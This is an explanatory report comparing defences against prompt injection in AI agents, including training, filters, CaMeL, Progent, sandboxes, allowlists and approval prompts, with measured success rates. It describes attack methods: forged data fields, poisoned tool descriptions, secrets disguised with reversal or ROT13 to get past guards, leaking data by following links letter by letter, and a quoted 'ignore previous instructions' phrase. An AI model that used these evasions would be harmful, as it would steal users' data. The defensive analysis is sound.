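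Guan said he knew that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version" (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Pinning is a standard precaution against tampered updates, so some of the more careful customers may have stayed exposed the longest.

The three companies had changed their products in response to Guan, so they could have told customers to update and added that the fix was partial. They may have hesitated because a CVE record normally says which versions are affected, and no version of a model is immune to planted text. But Cursor's and Claude Code's settings flaws did get CVE numbers.

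Customers cause some of these problems, for instance by giving an agent a token with too much access, as in Noma's demonstration on GitHub. But in the Cloudflare test, Tenet used the set-up that Cloudflare recommends.

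## Which defences stop which attacks, and at what cost?

Developers can try to make an agent recognise attacks, or they can limit what it can do after an attack has fooled it. Training and filters, which are meant to help with recognition, have fairly small downsides and now stop most ordinary planted instructions, but they do little against forged data. Limits are more reliable but usually have larger downsides, because they also interfere with ordinary work.

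### Training models to resist

Model makers train their models on examples of planted instructions so that the models follow the user and treat tool results as material to read. This training is probably the main reason familiar attacks now fail. In Choi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, GPT-5.2 obeyed almost none of the planted instructions with no added defence, and between 0 and 0.7% of them with various defences added. Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an OpenClaw assistant by email. Every attempt failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but its owner had also written rules against such requests into the prompt.

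Training a model to resist attacks costs the customer almost nothing, but it works best on attacks that resemble the training examples. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published training method, on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary model obeyed a crude "ignore previous instructions" attack 20 times out of 20, and the SecAlign model never did. When the planted text presented the leak as a routine part of the task, the SecAlign model leaked the secret 32.5% of the time and the ordinary model 21.2%. Results varied by about 13 percentage points between identical runs, so SecAlign probably didn't make the model more vulnerable, but it clearly didn't stop this attack.

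Forged data is harder to train against, because a model that treats a false sender field as real isn't disobeying any instruction. Choi and colleagues suggest training models to separate trusted from untrusted fields. Edelman's team found that training against one kind of imitation did not protect a model against another, so such training may take more than a few extra examples.

Developers who can't retrain a model can add defences to its prompt. Ying and colleagues tried nine such defences on a coding agent, and together they cut the attack success rate from 6.0% to 1.7%. The best two, which showed the model examples of attacks or stated whose instructions take priority, each let through one attack in 315. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, or enclosing that text in random characters, cut the rate only to about 3%.

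### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

An input filter checks text before the agent reads it. The simplest filters look for suspicious features. Ying and colleagues tested three of these on 315 planted texts. A list of known phrases caught none, and the best filter, which looks for heavy repetition, caught 17.8%. David C likewise warns against lists of forbidden phrases.

Filters that use a trained model can do better, but their results depend heavily on what they have learned to look for. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions in the AgentDojo test and none of the 108 forgeries. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether a page told its reader to disclose, sign or encode a secret, and it flagged all 80 of their attack pages and no clean ones. They treat this as a best case because their question described the attack.

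Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* notes that a small filter model may miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle that the agent's larger model can decode and follow, while a filter as capable as the agent makes every request slower and more expensive.

Filters can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *The Devil in the Context* (2026) tested two filters that each cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%. The agent completed 40% of its tasks with a filter based on a DeBERTa classifier and 90% with PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to find and delete planted instructions. This PromptArmor is a published method, not the security company of the same name. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases, so 7.5% would be three successful attacks.

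An output filter checks what the agent is about to do. MELON, for example, runs each step a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, something other than the request must have caused it. According to *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), this easily catches poisoned tool descriptions that give forceful orders, because the agent follows those orders whatever the user asked for. A subtler description that only corrupts a call the user wanted would probably pass. It also did not help against the cases in *The Devil in the Context*, where 20% of attacks succeeded with MELON in place.

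*Subverting Tool Arguments* reports better results with a pair of filters placed between the agent and its tools. One strips each outgoing call of private data the tool doesn't need, and the other removes instructions from the results. The filters substantially weakened most of the older tool-poisoning attacks. The first seems well suited to something like Invariant Labs' calculator, since a tool that adds two numbers has no use for a private key.

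Choi and colleagues tested an output filter that compared the agent's actions with the user's request. It only slightly reduced the share of data forgeries that succeeded, from 49.1% with no added defence to 45.4%.

### Keeping the planner away from strangers' text

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, doesn't try to spot attacks. It divides the work between two models and ordinary software:

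1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes a short program containing the tool calls.
2. A reading model, which can't call tools, goes through the emails or web pages and returns the values the program needs, such as a date or an address.
3. The software runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against rules. One rule might forbid sending a document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

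The split already removes most of the danger from planted instructions, because the model that reads them has no tools and the model that plans never sees them. Rahman and Kim built a simplified version in which only the planner holds the secret, and none of 80 disguised attempts to leak it succeeded. The agent gave a good summary in nine of ten harmless runs. They say this was an easy case, because the plan for summarising a page doesn't depend on what the page contains.

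In Choi and colleagues' test, the split reduced the success rate of forged-data attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%. It failed when the reading model took the forged record for a real one and returned the false sender's name, which the plan then used in the next step. IsolateGPT, another system that fixes a plan before reading anything, reduced the rate only to 40.7%.

With CaMeL's normal tracking, 23.1% of the forgeries still succeeded, even though the false value came from a stranger's text and labels should have caught it. Choi and colleagues found that the software lost the label whenever the reading model extracted a value, and reported this as a bug. The 23.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well tracking works when done correctly.

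CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 forgeries. It also tracks indirect influence. If a program pays a bill only when an email contains the word "approved", strict mode treats the payment as depending on untrusted text, even though nothing from the email appears in the payment.

The agent completed 83 of 96 ordinary tasks (86.5%) without the defence and 35 (36.5%) with it. Many useful requests depend on text that someone else wrote, such as paying the amount on an invoice or booking the hotel a colleague recommended. Choi and colleagues also extended the rules to cover the agent's final answer, which may have reduced task completion further. *The Devil in the Context* found a similar trade-off under CaMeL, where 2.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27.5% of tasks.

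*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes the code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, so each tool's description must give the exact output format. An ordinary agent can just look at the output. Writing the missing descriptions is a modest one-time job, which the paper counts as part of installing CaMeL. In the tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL also took significantly longer than prompt warnings or filters, partly because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool call.

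The split also does not protect against poisoned tools. *SPA* (2026) notes that a planner has to read the tool descriptions, so a malicious description can mislead it before any tool runs.

### Random marks and narrow permissions

Choi and colleagues tested a much lighter defence against forged fields. Each time a tool returns data, the software adds six random characters to every field name and tells the model to trust only fields that carry them. An attacker who writes an email in advance can't know the characters, so a fake sender field won't have the right ones. When the models only had to answer simple questions about JSON data, this cut the attack success rate from over 30% to 3.0% or less. On web pages, random button numbers stopped every attack unless the attacker guessed the right number.

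In the full agent test, 28.7% of forgeries still succeeded. Most of these added an item to a list that the agent then processed as a whole. If the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included the fake one even though its field names lacked the mark. Marks also can't protect plain text or Markdown, which have no field names to attach them to. Deleting all punctuation that could pass for a boundary worked about as well on JSON, but correct answers fell from over 80% to around 70% because web addresses and file paths need those characters.

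Progent, the other system with a good balance, checks every tool call against a policy that specifies which tools the agent may use for the task and with what inputs. It let 22.2% of forgeries through. It blocked an attack when the policy restricted the value the attacker had forged, and missed it otherwise. It's easy to write a rule that lists the accounts an agent may pay, but hard to write one that checks when a meeting really starts.

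Whether any of these is worth having depends on how often an agent meets a forged record and how much harm one does. Let u₀ and u₁ be the shares of ordinary tasks the agent completes without and with the defence, a₀ and a₁ the corresponding attack success rates, and q the share of tasks in which the agent meets a forgery. The defence pays for itself if one successful forgery does more harm than

H = (u₀ − u₁) / (q × (a₀ − a₁))

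completed tasks do good. The last column below assumes one forgery per 1,000 tasks, which is a guess:

| Added defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | H, in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% | |
| Random marks | 28.7% | 83.3% | about 160 |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% | about 190 |
| CaMeL, strict | 0% | 36.5% | about 1,000 |

If forgeries are ten times rarer, every value of H is ten times higher. The values in the two middle rows are rough, because random marks reduced the number of completed tasks by only three out of 96. Still, the harm from a forged payment could easily outweigh the benefit of 1,000 routine tasks, while a wrong date in a summary wouldn't justify even the lightest defence. A company could reasonably keep strict tracking for payments and use something lighter elsewhere.

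These results come from agents whose tools have named inputs and may not carry over to coding agents, which write free-form commands. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent for such an agent by breaking each command into parts and checking them against a list derived from the task. The agent then completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks on three of the four models with usable measurements. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. A CaMeL-style defence changed the attack success rate very little, and only training the model produced a measurable gain. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations.

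Plain account permissions add far less overhead. A read-only token or a separate account for each task takes some setting up, but no model has to judge anything. The protection is limited, though, because the GitHub agent that published a private README needed only permission to read and comment.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't stop planted text from misleading the agent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes with approval, advises running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted network access and no login keys or cloud passwords within reach. The drawbacks are that some work needs those passwords, and that an attack can still escape the sandbox when the developer runs files the agent has changed.

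Restricting where an agent can send data prevents theft more reliably than searching its messages for secrets. Rahman and Kim first tried a guard that searched outgoing messages for the secret token, but an attacker could get past it by asking the agent to write the token backwards. They improved the guard to undo several kinds of disguise, but it missed every token encoded with ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. A list of approved destinations blocked all these attacks because it doesn't depend on what the message contains.

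A list of approved destinations also blocks every legitimate destination that nobody has added. It can't stop a leak into a shared calendar that the attacker can read, or through an approved service that passes requests on, as Bing did for Copilot. It also doesn't help against attacks that cause damage without sending anything out.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests ChatGPT can make. According to its help page, planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user typed or a search returned, but in July Ayush Paul showed that Claude would also follow links on pages it had already opened. His site offered one link per letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic fixed this by removing the tool's ability to follow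 such links.

### Asking the user first

Approval prompts should catch attacks that get past the other defences, but people don't read them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem able to say no when a request is worth their attention.

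Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment, so people guarding a real project may do somewhat better.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. A classifier reviews each action in place of the user and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic then commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's similar reviewer, down from 19.03% with no restrictions.

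The zero success rate is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. Without any safeguards, the newest Claude models failed only 0.09% of the time, which would be about two runs in 2,160, so training had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The attackers had also tuned their texts against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

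Within weeks, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. No single step looked dangerous. In a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malware, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agrees that a classifier is better than endless prompts, but he wants sandboxes as well. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a package whose test instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

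### The Rule of Two and what it gives up

Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted content (A), reaching private data or sensitive systems (B), and changing things or communicating externally (C). The developer must choose which to leave out. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that could be tricked by a spam message into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), keep it away from real data (A and C), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (A and B). An agent can also switch pairs during a session, for example by researching on the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

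People want an email assistant because it can read strangers' mail, look things up in the inbox and reply, and each of Meta's three versions removes part of that. Meta admits that some uses in high demand don't fit the rule, such as background jobs in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule calls for a person to supervise any agent that needs all three abilities, but the 13.6% refusal rate suggests that this supervision is often weak.

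David C relays a stricter idea, that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. The Record reports that the person who proposed it expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The loss would be small for some jobs, such as answering a customer's support ticket, which rarely requires more than that customer's own records. With only those rights, the agent in the Supabase demonstration would have had no access to the secret tokens it copied. An assistant that works through a mixed inbox would lose nearly all its capabilities, because almost any stranger can write to it.

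Governments have mostly advised companies to accept such losses for now. On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns that a phishing email could get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for human approval of actions where mistakes would be serious, including system resets and outgoing network traffic, and prioritises containing risk over efficiency. In August the Australian Signals Directorate told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

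OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives companies a more permissive version of the same advice. In its example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug finds text in the repository telling it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense". It recommends that the repository's own rules block both changes, and that the agent be able to propose a fix but not merge it. A reviewing model may flag doubtful actions, but companies should never rely on it alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. By that standard, auto mode is useful alongside a sandbox but is a poor replacement for it.

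### Defences against attack classes

Most combinations of defence and attack are untested, so many entries below are judgements based on how the attacks work. "Limits damage" means the attack still works on the agent, but the agent can do less harm.

| Defence | Planted instructions | Forged data | Poisoned tools | Data theft | Takeover of machines and pipelines | Saved or spreading text | Main cost |
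|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Stops most | Misses | Unclear | Stops most | Partly; not settings that run on opening | Partly | Little for the customer |
| Filters | Partly | Misses | Catch forceful ones | Partly | Partly | Often miss polite notes | Delay, false alarms |
| Separate planner and reader | Stops most | Stops about half | Misses | Stops most | Little gain in one test | Only if saved notes never reach the planner | Less flexible plans |
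| Strict data tracking | Stops most | Stops | Partly | Stops most | Little gain in one test | Only if labels survive saving | Over half of the tasks it could otherwise do |
| Random marks on fields | Misses | Partly; needs field names | Misses | Misses | Only forged fields | Misses | Very little |
| Narrow permissions | Limits damage | Partly | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Setting up; some lost tasks |
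| Sandbox | Limits damage | Misses most | Limits damage | Only with network limits | Limits damage, but changed files can leave | Stopped one test worm | Work that needs outside access |
| Limits on connections | Misses harm done inside | Misses | Partly | Stops unknown addresses, not trusted go-betweens | Partly | Slows it | Blocked legitimate sites |
| Human approval | Partly | Misses most | Weak | Partly | Weak in long sessions, absent in unattended jobs | Weak | Time and attention |
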